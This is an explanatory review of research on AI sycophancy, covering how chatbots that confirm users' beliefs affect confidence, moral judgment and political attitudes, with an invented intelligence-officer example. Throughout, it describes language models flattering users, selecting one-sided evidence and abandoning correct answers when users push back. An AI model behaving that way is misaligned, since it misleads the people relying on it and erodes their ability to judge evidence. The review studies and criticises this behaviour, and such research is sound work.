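# How AI advice that confirms existing beliefs affects the judgment and confidence of analysts and decision-makers

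## What belief-confirming advice is and how its effects are measured

Belief-confirming advice supports what a person already thinks, whether or not the person is right. People have always gotten it from friends and subordinates, and now they also get it from large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Suppose an intelligence officer sees a neighbouring army assemble for an autumn exercise and suspects that the exercise is cover for an attack. The officer describes this suspicion to an AI assistant and asks for an assessment. The assistant compliments the officer's eye for detail, calls the concern well founded and lists the signs that support it: field hospitals near the border, more fuel than an exercise needs and an early call-up of reservists. It doesn't mention that the same army brought field hospitals to its last two autumn exercises and went home without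 attacking.

The advice could now change the officer in four ways. The officer could come to expect a general offensive instead of a limited raid. The officer's confidence could rise, say from 60% to 80%, while the belief stays the same. The officer could stop looking for evidence early, so that nobody requests the satellite pass that might have provided evidence against an attack. And the officer might take the next question to the same assistant instead of a sceptical colleague. Researchers can find one of these changes without the others, so it matters which one they measured.

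Such an officer seldom works alone. A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, develop options and write plans for a commander. An intelligence assessment team writes judgments about a situation or an adversary, usually with a stated likelihood and level of confidence. A staff may base its plans on these judgments. No known study has tested agreeable language models on serving intelligence teams. Most experiments on such models used civilians recruited online, so applying their results to the officer's work is an inference.

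### The basic terms

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence supports. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers that use the term and surveyed 106 experts. Almost all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Belief-confirming advice is a broader term because it also includes agreement that the evidence supports.

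Confirmation bias is a person's tendency to seek, favour or overweight evidence for a belief they already hold. Part of this bias comes from how people search. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes the common habit of looking for things that would be true if one's hypothesis were true. This habit is close to the best strategy when what one is looking for is rare, but it misleads when the same evidence would appear even if the hypothesis were false. For example, an officer who suspects an attack and looks for field hospitals will find them even if the army is only planning an exercise.

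Confidence here means how likely a person says their own judgment is to be right. Intelligence services often use the word more narrowly, for the quality of the sources behind a judgment. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a person is 80% confident in each of ten judgments, eight should prove right. If only six do, the person is overconfident. A single judgment cannot show this, because an officer who was 80% confident of an attack that never came may have been well calibrated but unlucky. Higher confidence is not harmful in itself. If advice raises an analyst's confidence from 60% to 80%, and the share of correct judgments also rises from 60% to 80%, the analyst is better informed and just as well calibrated.

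Groupthink is psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group drifts toward agreement instead of testing alternatives. It happens between people, so an experiment with one participant and one chatbot can't measure it, only the effects on that participant.

### What an agreeable reply contains

The reply to the officer combined a warm tone (the compliment), explicit agreement ("well founded") and a one-sided selection of evidence (the list of signs, which left out the two earlier exercises). These can occur separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, point out that a model can disagree while praising excessively, or agree without praise. One-sided selection can also occur without warmth or agreement, since a neutral-sounding list of true facts may still support only one side. Researchers have paid less attention to such selection than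 to open agreement. In the review by Ye and colleagues, 44 of the 70 papers dealt with open agreement on checkable claims, and 16 with slanted framing, selective evidence or omission on matters of opinion.

The selection of facts is probably the main concern for an analyst, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the officer starts at even odds of an attack and six independent signs exist. Three are each twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not, and the other three are each twice as likely if it is not. Seeing all six would leave the officer at 50%. If the officer sees only the first three and takes them for a fair sample, the odds double three times to eight to one, or 89%. The officer's only mistake was to trust the sample, since every fact in it was true. For this reason, Batista and Griffiths argue that sycophantic AI can mislead even a perfectly rational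 user who has no confirmation bias.

The few experiments that test the components of belief-confirming advice separately have consistent results. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave people replies about a personal conflict, varying the tone (warm and human-like, or neutral and machine-like) separately from whether the reply endorsed the user's conduct. Endorsement affected how far people thought they were in the right, but tone made no significant difference. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) separated validating language from one-sided facts in political conversations. According to Ye and colleagues, validation mainly made people enjoy the conversation and think well of the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

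*Just the Facts* (2026) offers some indirect support. In the study, an AI discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. A version that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points on average, compared with 3.8 points for a version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Those facts contradicted the belief, and facts chosen to confirm a belief might work differently. Still, the pattern suggests that the warm tone in the officer's reply would mostly affect the choice of adviser, while the list of signs would mostly affect the estimate.

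### Confirming a right belief and confirming a wrong one

If the exercise really is cover for an attack, the agreeable reply pushed the officer towards the truth. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore use "sycophancy" only for inappropriate agreement, meaning validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They also count a strong challenge to a valid claim as a fault. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) adds a further condition: the model must first have answered a neutral version of the question correctly. Otherwise, it may agree with a wrong claim because it lacks the correct information.

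Both tests require knowing the correct answer, which the officer won't learn until the exercise ends. But the officer can find out whether the assistant would have agreed with the opposite view. If it would have confirmed "this is only an exercise" just as readily, its agreement is not evidence of an attack, even if the attack comes. Ordinary assistants may behave this way. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a small OpenAI model 1,591 personal disputes, each told once from either side, and the model cleared both parties in about a quarter of them.

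### Why language models agree

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the assistant until its replies score highly with that model. If raters reward agreement, the assistant learns to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters do this, using 15,000 pairs of replies from ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features and estimated how much each feature shifted the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage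 points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. Anthropic's model was already sycophantic before this last stage of training, so the earlier stages probably contribute too.

Later work suggests that raters are less to blame for agreeable AI replies than they had seemed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, examined three sets of ratings, including Anthropic's. In Anthropic's set, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; in the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable. In a set from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest when the user was right, but in the set of votes from users of a public chatbot site, it was also strong when the user made a mistaken moral claim.

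Even a weak preference for agreeing replies can have consequences, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the size of this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Let *p* be the share of replies that agree with a user's false belief before training, *g* the extra score that agreeing replies earn on average over correcting ones, and *β* the strength of the training. When *β* is small, training changes the share by roughly *β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*. The share therefore rises when *g* is positive and falls when it is negative, but it changes little if the model almost never agreed with the false belief before training. When they scored agreeing and correcting replies with publicly available preference models, *g* was positive on roughly 30–40% of the prompts in which the user had made a mistake.

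### How to read the experiments

Most of the relevant studies randomly assign participants to assistants, which makes the groups alike on average in everything except the advice. If participants chose their own assistant, those who like flattery might pick a flattering one, and researchers could not separate the assistant's effect from differences between the users.

Many studies also take ratings before and after the conversation. Naveed and Fain had 200 people rate their agreement with three policy statements and their confidence in that opinion, discuss each statement with one of four versions of an assistant, and rate both again. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The difference between the groups' changes is more informative than this average rise, which can't be credited to the AI because a few minutes' thought about a four-day working week may make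 people surer of their view without any AI.

Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data, which leaves them less room to pick whichever result looks best afterwards. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did. Batista and Griffiths, for example, list their departures.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often report effect sizes in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer is from the average. If confidence ratings average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 4 points, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. One officer would barely notice this effect, but it could matter over thousands of judgments. The two effects in *Just the Facts* were 0.57 standard deviations with facts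 and 0.22 without.

The comparison condition, which is what researchers measure the agreeable AI against, is the easiest part of a study to misread. In an invented example, 400 analysts share the same mistaken view and hold it with an average confidence of 60%. Researchers randomly assign them to four groups of 100, and each analyst rates their confidence again at the end.

| Group | Average confidence afterwards | Agreeable AI against this group |
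|---|---|---|
| Agreeable AI | 70% | – |
| No AI, same time to think | 70% | no difference |
| Ordinary AI | 66% | 4 points higher |
| Critical AI | 50% | 20 points higher |

The measured effect of agreeable AI depends on the comparison group. Analysts who used it would be 20 points more confident in a false belief than those who used the critical AI, but no more confident than those who worked without AI. Both results would be correct, because the 20-point gap comes from the critical AI lowering confidence in the false belief.

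Studies differ in what they compare sycophantic AI with. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones and had no group without advice. Naveed and Fain found that confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with an assistant told to put accuracy before agreement, against 3.6% with the ordinary version. Because they had no group without AI, their results cannot show whether the first assistant raised new doubts or the second prevented doubts people would have had anyway. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral AI because affirmation and challenge may each have their own effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary AI and a more sycophantic one with no chat. They argue that studies without a no-chat group cannot show how consulting an AI affects a decision.

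The objection is sound, but the other comparisons are still useful. A headquarters deciding whether to give its analysts an assistant needs the comparison with no AI. One that already has an assistant and must choose its settings needs the comparison between an agreeable version and a critical one. Where the assistant replaces a sceptical colleague, the critical AI may more closely represent what the analysts have lost.

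## Personal conflicts: more conviction and less willingness to make amends

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published three experiments in *Science* comparing an agreeable AI with a critical one. Participants judged conduct in quarrels between friends and relatives, a very different task from judging an army's intentions. But the experiments are large and preregistered, and in one, participants discussed a real event from their own lives. The researchers first measured how readily commercial language models take a user's side.

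### How often the models sided with the user

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 11,587 prompts of three kinds. Of these, 3,027 were requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers kept only posts where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The remaining 6,560 were statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as a plan to lie about having sent some documents.

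On the advice requests, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the replies that took a clear position, compared with 39% for the human advisers. The models cleared the user of wrongdoing in 51% of the forum posts, compared with 0% for humans. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions on average, with rates ranging from 22% to 71% across models.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans, is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), it covers the advice requests and the forum posts, where the gaps were 48 and 51 points. For the advice requests, the AI rate of 87% was more than double the human rate of 39%. For the forum posts, the human rate was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The figure is commonly misread as a relative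 increase. For example, Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view.

The forum result is weaker evidence than it looks. The human rate is zero only because the researchers selected posts where the top comment, which they took as the verdict, blamed the poster. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have cleared about half of the posters. The figure could therefore reflect poor judgment rather than a lean towards the user.

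The advice requests are better evidence that the models lean toward endorsement, but for these requests Cheng and colleagues left out replies that took no explicit position, which removed 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 69% of the human ones. When they instead counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, nine models still exceeded the human rate and two small ones did not.

There is also a dispute over which humans to compare the models with. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that online comments and expert replies may not reflect ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too. The researchers defended the use of outsiders with no stake in the conflict in their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, because users often take AI for a neutral outsider.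 They added that paid online raters gave similar results, but they don't know how close friends would compare. The survey found the models more agreeable than strangers, but it is unknown whether they are more agreeable than a friend or an officer's subordinates.

The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the rates are out of date. Anthropic examined how people used its Claude models for personal guidance in March and April 2026. Its classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. These rates don't measure endorsement of the user's actions, so they don't show how far the 87% has fallen.

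### Two experiments with written conflicts

In the first experiment, 804 people in the United States each read one of four posts from the Reddit forum, each about a personal conflict, and imagined having written it. The forum had blamed the author in all four, while GPT-4o had judged the author not at fault. In one post, a man whose wife is six weeks pregnant tells his parents and then his siblings the news at Christmas, in his brother's home. The brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the day.

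Each participant then read one AI reply. The agreeable reply to the Christmas story said that sharing joyful news is natural and that the author had tried to be considerate. The critical reply said the news could have waited for a more private occasion. So the replies differed in their arguments as well as their verdicts, and the critical one followed the reasoning of the forum's top comment.

After writing a message to the other person in the story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right or wrong their own behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three answers into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

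The second experiment repeated this task with another 801 people. The researchers told some of them that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, but an AI had written all the replies. The table shows how the agreeable groups differed from the critical groups in these experiments and in the live chat that followed.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt rightness | Willingness to repair |
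|---|---|---|---|
| Written conflicts, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Written conflicts, AI or human label | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The differences in points are easier to interpret than the percentages, which are relative to the critical group's average and so depend on how the scale is numbered. In the first experiment, average felt rightness was about 3.3 in the critical group and 5.3 in the agreeable one. If the same answers were numbered 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the 62% difference would become about 89%.

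Felt rightness also differs from confidence. In the first experiment, the two groups' average ratings fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint of 4, so one group tended to think the author had behaved badly and the other tended to think the author had behaved well. The groups believed different things, but they may have been equally sure. These participants also started with no belief of their own for the AI to confirm, since they had only just read a stranger's account.

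The messages participants wrote are closer to behaviour than a rating is. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. However, nobody received these messages, and the instructions asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages partly repeat people's judgment of whether they were right.

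### A live chat about a real conflict

For the third experiment, the researchers looked for people who had been through a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party or visiting an ex's art show without telling a partner. They wanted low-stakes conflicts in which either side might have a case. They recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who had no similar experience. After an attention check, 800 remained.

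Each participant described the conflict to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it over eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version to view the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to view them as the opposite. Both were polite and empathetic, and neither was supposed to suggest an action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it.

Participants who talked to the agreeable version felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. By a rough calculation from the reported margins of error, these effects are about 0.6 and 0.26 standard deviations. Both are smaller than the effects in the written conflicts, perhaps because people already had a view of their own quarrel and no crowd had found them at fault. The smaller figures are probably the better guide to everyday use, since these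 people knew the facts and had to live with the relationship.

The agreeable chatbot also raised the other person's point of view much less often than the critical one, in fewer than 10% of its replies. This is the same one-sided selection as in the autumn-exercise example. The researchers suggest that this omission may explain why its users were less willing to make amends, but the experiment can't confirm this because they did not vary the omission separately from the chatbot's verdict.

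### Trust and the wish to return

People preferred the AI that agreed with them. In all three experiments, they rated the quality of its replies roughly 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues measured trust in its competence (such as whether it seemed capable and dependable) and in its integrity (such as whether it seemed truthful). In the first experiment and the live chat, trust in its competence was 6% to 8% higher and trust in its integrity 6% to 9% higher. In both, people rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

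These differences are modest, and nobody had to choose between the two AIs. In a later experiment for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose between them. The agreeable AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in policy discussions, where people rated a more accurate but less agreeable assistant lower on respect.

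Few people seem to notice when an AI is siding with them. In the live chat, 7% of participants with the agreeable version and 8% of those with the critical version spontaneously described the AI as objective or unbiased. One reason may be that models phrase their support indirectly. In an example from Stanford, a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model took the user's side without saying "you were right", by calling the behavior "unconventional" and attributing it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

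### What changed the effect and what did not

Whether the reply was warm or neutral did not significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Tone affected only their trust in the AI's integrity, which warmth increased more for critical replies than for agreeable ones. If this holds elsewhere, making an assistant sound less warm will not remove the influence of its agreement.

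Labelling replies as AI-written did not help either. In the second experiment, people trusted the same reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought an AI had written it, but an agreeable reply shifted their judgments about equally under either label.

A more explicit warning also seems to fail. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,800 people in a similar eight-turn chat with an agreeable AI. Participants saw no label, a notice that the chatbot was not human, or a warning about sycophancy, with or without a statement of its harms. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

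In the second experiment, both effects were larger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. This may mean that a reputation for neutrality makes agreement more persuasive. But the researchers asked people how objective the adviser seemed and did not vary this experimentally, so the influence could run the other way. Someone who found the reply convincing for other reasons might have called the adviser objective as a result.

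Age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI did not reliably change the size of the effects. People with a more positive attitude towards AI responded more strongly in the first experiment, but Cheng and colleagues found no reliable sign of this in the live chat. The results therefore give little reason to think that agreeable AI affects only gullible or inexperienced users.

### What the comparison with a critic leaves open

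These results are hard to interpret mainly because some or all of the gap may come from the critical AI used as the comparison, as with the 400 invented analysts. The experiments can't show how much of it does, because they had no group without advice and participants gave their ratings only after the reply or the chat.

One of the researchers' own checks suggests that the critical version contributed substantially to the result. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5, without special instructions, continue the conversations from the live chat. Both endorsed the users' actions at rates much closer to the agreeable version's than to the critical version's. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing an ordinary 2025 assistant with one instructed to find the user at fault.

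Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which shares two authors with that study, later tested a neutral AI, created by having a second model remove validating language from each reply. Over three weeks, people held 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, a neutral or a challenging AI. Those with the agreeable AI felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation about a conflict with the agreeable AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI.

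These results suggest that much of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the critic, but they aren't conclusive because the questions differed and a neutral AI may still seem approving. The three-week study included people who used no AI, but they completed only the first and last surveys, so their certainty can't be compared with that of AI users after each conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann compared agreeable AI with no chat and found that the agreeable AI moderated people's economic choices.

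It is also unclear which group ended up closer to the truth. In the written conflicts, the critical reply agreed with the forum, so anyone who accepts the forum's verdict can conclude that the agreeable reply misled people. The live chat had no outside verdict for comparison. The critical AI condemned users whatever they told it, including any who had behaved well, so some people may have become more willing to make apologies they didn't owe.

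Cheng and colleagues measured intentions at the end of one session and did not check whether anyone later apologized. Repeated use could strengthen the effect. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a person interacts with a model. In the three-week study, however, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly.

### From quarrels to professional judgment

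Some of these findings depend on people's wish to think well of themselves. Someone who is told they treated a sister-in-law fairly feels relieved and has one less reason to apologize. An officer estimating the chance of an attack has nobody to apologize to and may have no stake in either answer. The size of the effects on how right people feel and how willing they are to make amends is therefore a poor guide to how far an agreeable assistant would move such an estimate. Quarrels at work are a closer case. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) covers both work and private quarrels, with AI replies at five levels of validation.

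Other findings depend less on guilt, so they more plausibly apply to analysts. An assistant that rarely mentions the other party's point of view would be little help to someone trying to understand an adversary. An analyst who thinks the assistant is a neutral outsider might count its agreement as a second opinion, even if they know a machine wrote the reply. If analysts reacted like the participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they might also show fewer assessments to sceptical colleagues before sending them out. In its experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a personal problem with an agreeable AI felt more strongly than those with a neutral AI that they had talked it through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort.

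Both kinds of finding apply when analysts have their own record to defend. Suppose the officer had already told the commander that an attack was coming, and a colleague then pointed out the two earlier exercises. Revising the estimate would mean admitting a mistake, and an assistant that called the original warning reasonable would make that admission easier to avoid.

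## Political and policy discussions: certainty and the appeal of agreement

Political conversations test belief-confirming advice more directly than a stranger's quarrel on Reddit does, because most people already have a view for the AI to confirm on subjects like gun control, and researchers can measure that view before and after the chat. Politics is also somewhat closer to intelligence work. A large difference is that no later event will show who was right about gun control, while the officer watching the autumn exercise will eventually learn whether an attack came.

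### Three experiments on divisive issues

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

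- a sycophantic chatbot, with instructions to validate and affirm the person's view on gun control
- a disagreeable chatbot, with instructions to question that view and open the person up to other perspectives
- an ordinary chatbot, which discussed gun control without any instructions from the researchers
- a control chatbot, which talked about owning dogs and cats.

Before and after the conversation, people rated how much they agreed with gun control and how sure they were of their position. Attitude extremity is how far that position is from neutral in either direction, so a strong supporter and a strong opponent can be equally extreme. Extremity and certainty can change independently, since a person can be very sure of a moderate view.

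The second experiment repeated the first with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers kept the numbers of Democratic and Republican supporters fairly even in each experiment, so the results cover both sides of American politics.

Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes a rise of 2.68 percentage points in extremity and 4.04 in certainty. With the disagreeable chatbot, extremity fell by 2.28 points compared with the control conversation.

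The experiments on personal conflicts did not establish whether the agreeable AI or the critical one had moved people. The chat about pets helps answer this because a third group used the same model to discuss a subject unrelated to the belief. If both of Iyer's extremity figures use that group as the baseline, the gap between the two chatbots' effects was about 5 points, and the sycophantic one accounts for slightly more than half of it, so agreement had an effect of its own.

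The rise in certainty was small, however, equivalent to an officer's confidence in an attack going from 60% to 64%. Part of it may also have come from thinking about gun control rather than from the chatbot's agreement, because people in the control group didn't think about gun control during their chat. People who used the ordinary chatbot also spent their time on gun control, and their attitudes did not become significantly more extreme, which is partial evidence against this explanation.

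The paper's title uses the word "overconfidence", but higher certainty about abortion is not overconfidence in the sense of poor calibration, because nobody can score an opinion on abortion as correct. The self-ratings are better evidence of misjudgment. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short conversation about immigration can't have made them more intelligent, so the chatbot must have changed how they saw themselves. An analyst with a higher opinion of their own intelligence might see less need for a colleague's review, but the researchers did not test anything like that.

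People also enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and consistently chose them over disagreeable ones. They viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had designed both to lean, one towards the user's view and the other away from it. People seem to have judged bias more by which way a chatbot leaned than by whether it leaned at all. This result is stronger than the one from the personal conflicts, where similarly small shares of people spontaneously called the agreeable and critical versions objective. If it carries over to intelligence work, analysts would notice when an assistant is slanted against their views but miss it when the slant favors them.

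### One-sided facts and validation

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested whether approval or one-sided facts change attitudes. They dropped the ordinary chatbot and used two versions each of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots. One version gave facts about the topic, while the other validated or disagreed without giving any.

When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference in extremity when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, and that validation drove the effect on enjoyment.

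This fits the earlier calculation, in which three true but one-sided signs of an attack misled the officer. A compliment contains no information about gun control or an army's plans, so it is no reason to revise a belief about either.

The experiment's comparison of sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots that gave facts doesn't show how much of the difference came from confirming facts and how much from opposing ones. Iyer also describes the sycophantic version as using facts to validate the user, so people may have received facts and approval together. The evidence that approval alone had little effect on attitudes is therefore stronger than the evidence that one-sided facts would have had the same effect without approval as with it.

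Even so, like the findings on personal conflicts, this result suggests that an analyst's AI assistant would keep most of its influence even without the flattery. Asking the assistant for evidence against a view would more directly address how it selects facts.

### What the paper supports on disagreeable and ordinary chatbots

Writers who cite these experiments describe two of the results differently. One is whether disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme. In the abstract of the paper's first version, from September 2025, Rathje and colleagues write that these chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty. Iyer's figure of 2.28 points agrees with them. Conlon and Schwardmann's May 2026 summary says only that chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Both descriptions can be right if the effect held overall but not for every topic or measure.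 The abstract is good evidence that disagreeable chatbots lowered extremity and certainty in these experiments, but weaker evidence that they would do so on any given topic.

Conlon and Schwardmann write that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of ordinary chatbots. Iyer reports more narrowly that GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect. Each version in the first experiment had only about 270 users, and even the chatbot instructed to validate people moved extremity by less than 3 points. If an ordinary chatbot had half that effect, it would have been hard to tell from one with none.

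The safest reading is that the experiments show what happens when someone instructs a chatbot to agree. They don't show that an ordinary 2025 assistant hardened political views, though it may have done so slightly.

### Four versions of one assistant

An assistant can be quite sycophantic without being told to be. Naveed and Fain measured how sycophantic an ordinary assistant was, then asked what users thought of a version that agreed less. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model.

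The version called objective had instructions to judge claims on their merits, point out errors directly and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. It also had instructions to stay respectful and not to disagree for the sake of it. A mildly agreeable version had to affirm the user before gently raising any concern. A strongly agreeable version had to put agreement ahead of accuracy, and its instructions included the line "Never say the user is wrong." The ordinary version received no special instructions.

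Naveed and Fain first ran the four versions through published tests. In one set of questions, each had two possible answers, and a model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time. The objective version matched it 54.8% of the time, the ordinary version 71.7% and the strongly agreeable version 89.5%.

The versions differed most under pressure. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, each version answered a question and a user then repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. At the end, the objective version was right on 81.9% of the questions, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version on 8.7%. All four versions scored between 53% and 54.3% on a general-knowledge test without pressure, so the gap reflects how readily they dropped correct answers rather than differences in knowledge. Most of the changes came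 early in the conversation.

Suppose the officer asks whether field hospitals are unusual in an autumn exercise. The assistant correctly answers that they are not, but the officer insists that they are. If the test results carried over to this case, the objective version would usually keep its answer, and the strongly agreeable one would almost always give it up. The agreeable version would then appear to confirm the officer's claim when it was only repeating it.

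A user can influence the assistant without arguing a point. In another test, the versions gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. When the user said they liked the piece, the ordinary version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 65.2% for the objective version. When the user claimed to have written the piece, the figures were 79.5% and 64.4%. The instructions to be objective reduced the problem but did not remove it, so an analyst who wants a frank opinion of a draft would do better not to reveal that they wrote it or like it.

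### Lower ratings for the more accurate version

In the first of their two user studies, the policy discussions described earlier, Naveed and Fain had 200 people each talk to one of these versions about stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants then rated on five-point scales how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were.

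The table shows accuracy under pressure alongside the results of these discussions. The ratings are differences from the objective version, adjusted for the topic and for people's initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with it.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Opinion changed | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 36.1% | 13.9% |
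| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 38.9% | 9.7% |

People rated the objective version lower than each of the others on respect and satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap. The objective version still averaged between 3.6 and 3.8 on all three ratings, above the middle of the scale, so people didn't reject it.

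People did not rate either agreeable version significantly higher than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust, possibly because the ordinary version already agreed with them so much that more agreement added nothing they valued.

The accuracy column and the ratings come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. There is no correct answer on the four-day week, so people never saw the objective version reject a mistake that the others accepted. If they had noticed the strongly agreeable version endorsing a plain falsehood, they might have rated it much lower.

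The study also can't show what people disliked about the objective version, which was instructed to disagree when it had grounds to, but also to be brief and skip unnecessary praise. Someone who rated it low on respect may have resented the disagreement, the curt manner or both. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary the two separately. The difference matters to a military staff because developers can fix a curt manner without affecting accuracy.

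### Opinions, confidence and writing

The four versions differed much more in how people judged them than in how they affected people's views on the issues. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with little difference between versions. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26% to 28% with the others. This difference would be expected if agreement hardens views, but Naveed and Fain present these shares only as a description of the data.

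The difference in how often confidence fell rests on small numbers. Of roughly 150 discussions per version, confidence fell in about 21 with the objective version and about 5 with the ordinary one. The direct comparison was statistically significant, but the overall test across all four versions narrowly missed the usual threshold after correction for the number of outcomes examined. Falls in confidence also did not become steadily rarer as the assistant became more agreeable. They were more common with the strongly agreeable version than with the ordinary one, though this may be chance.

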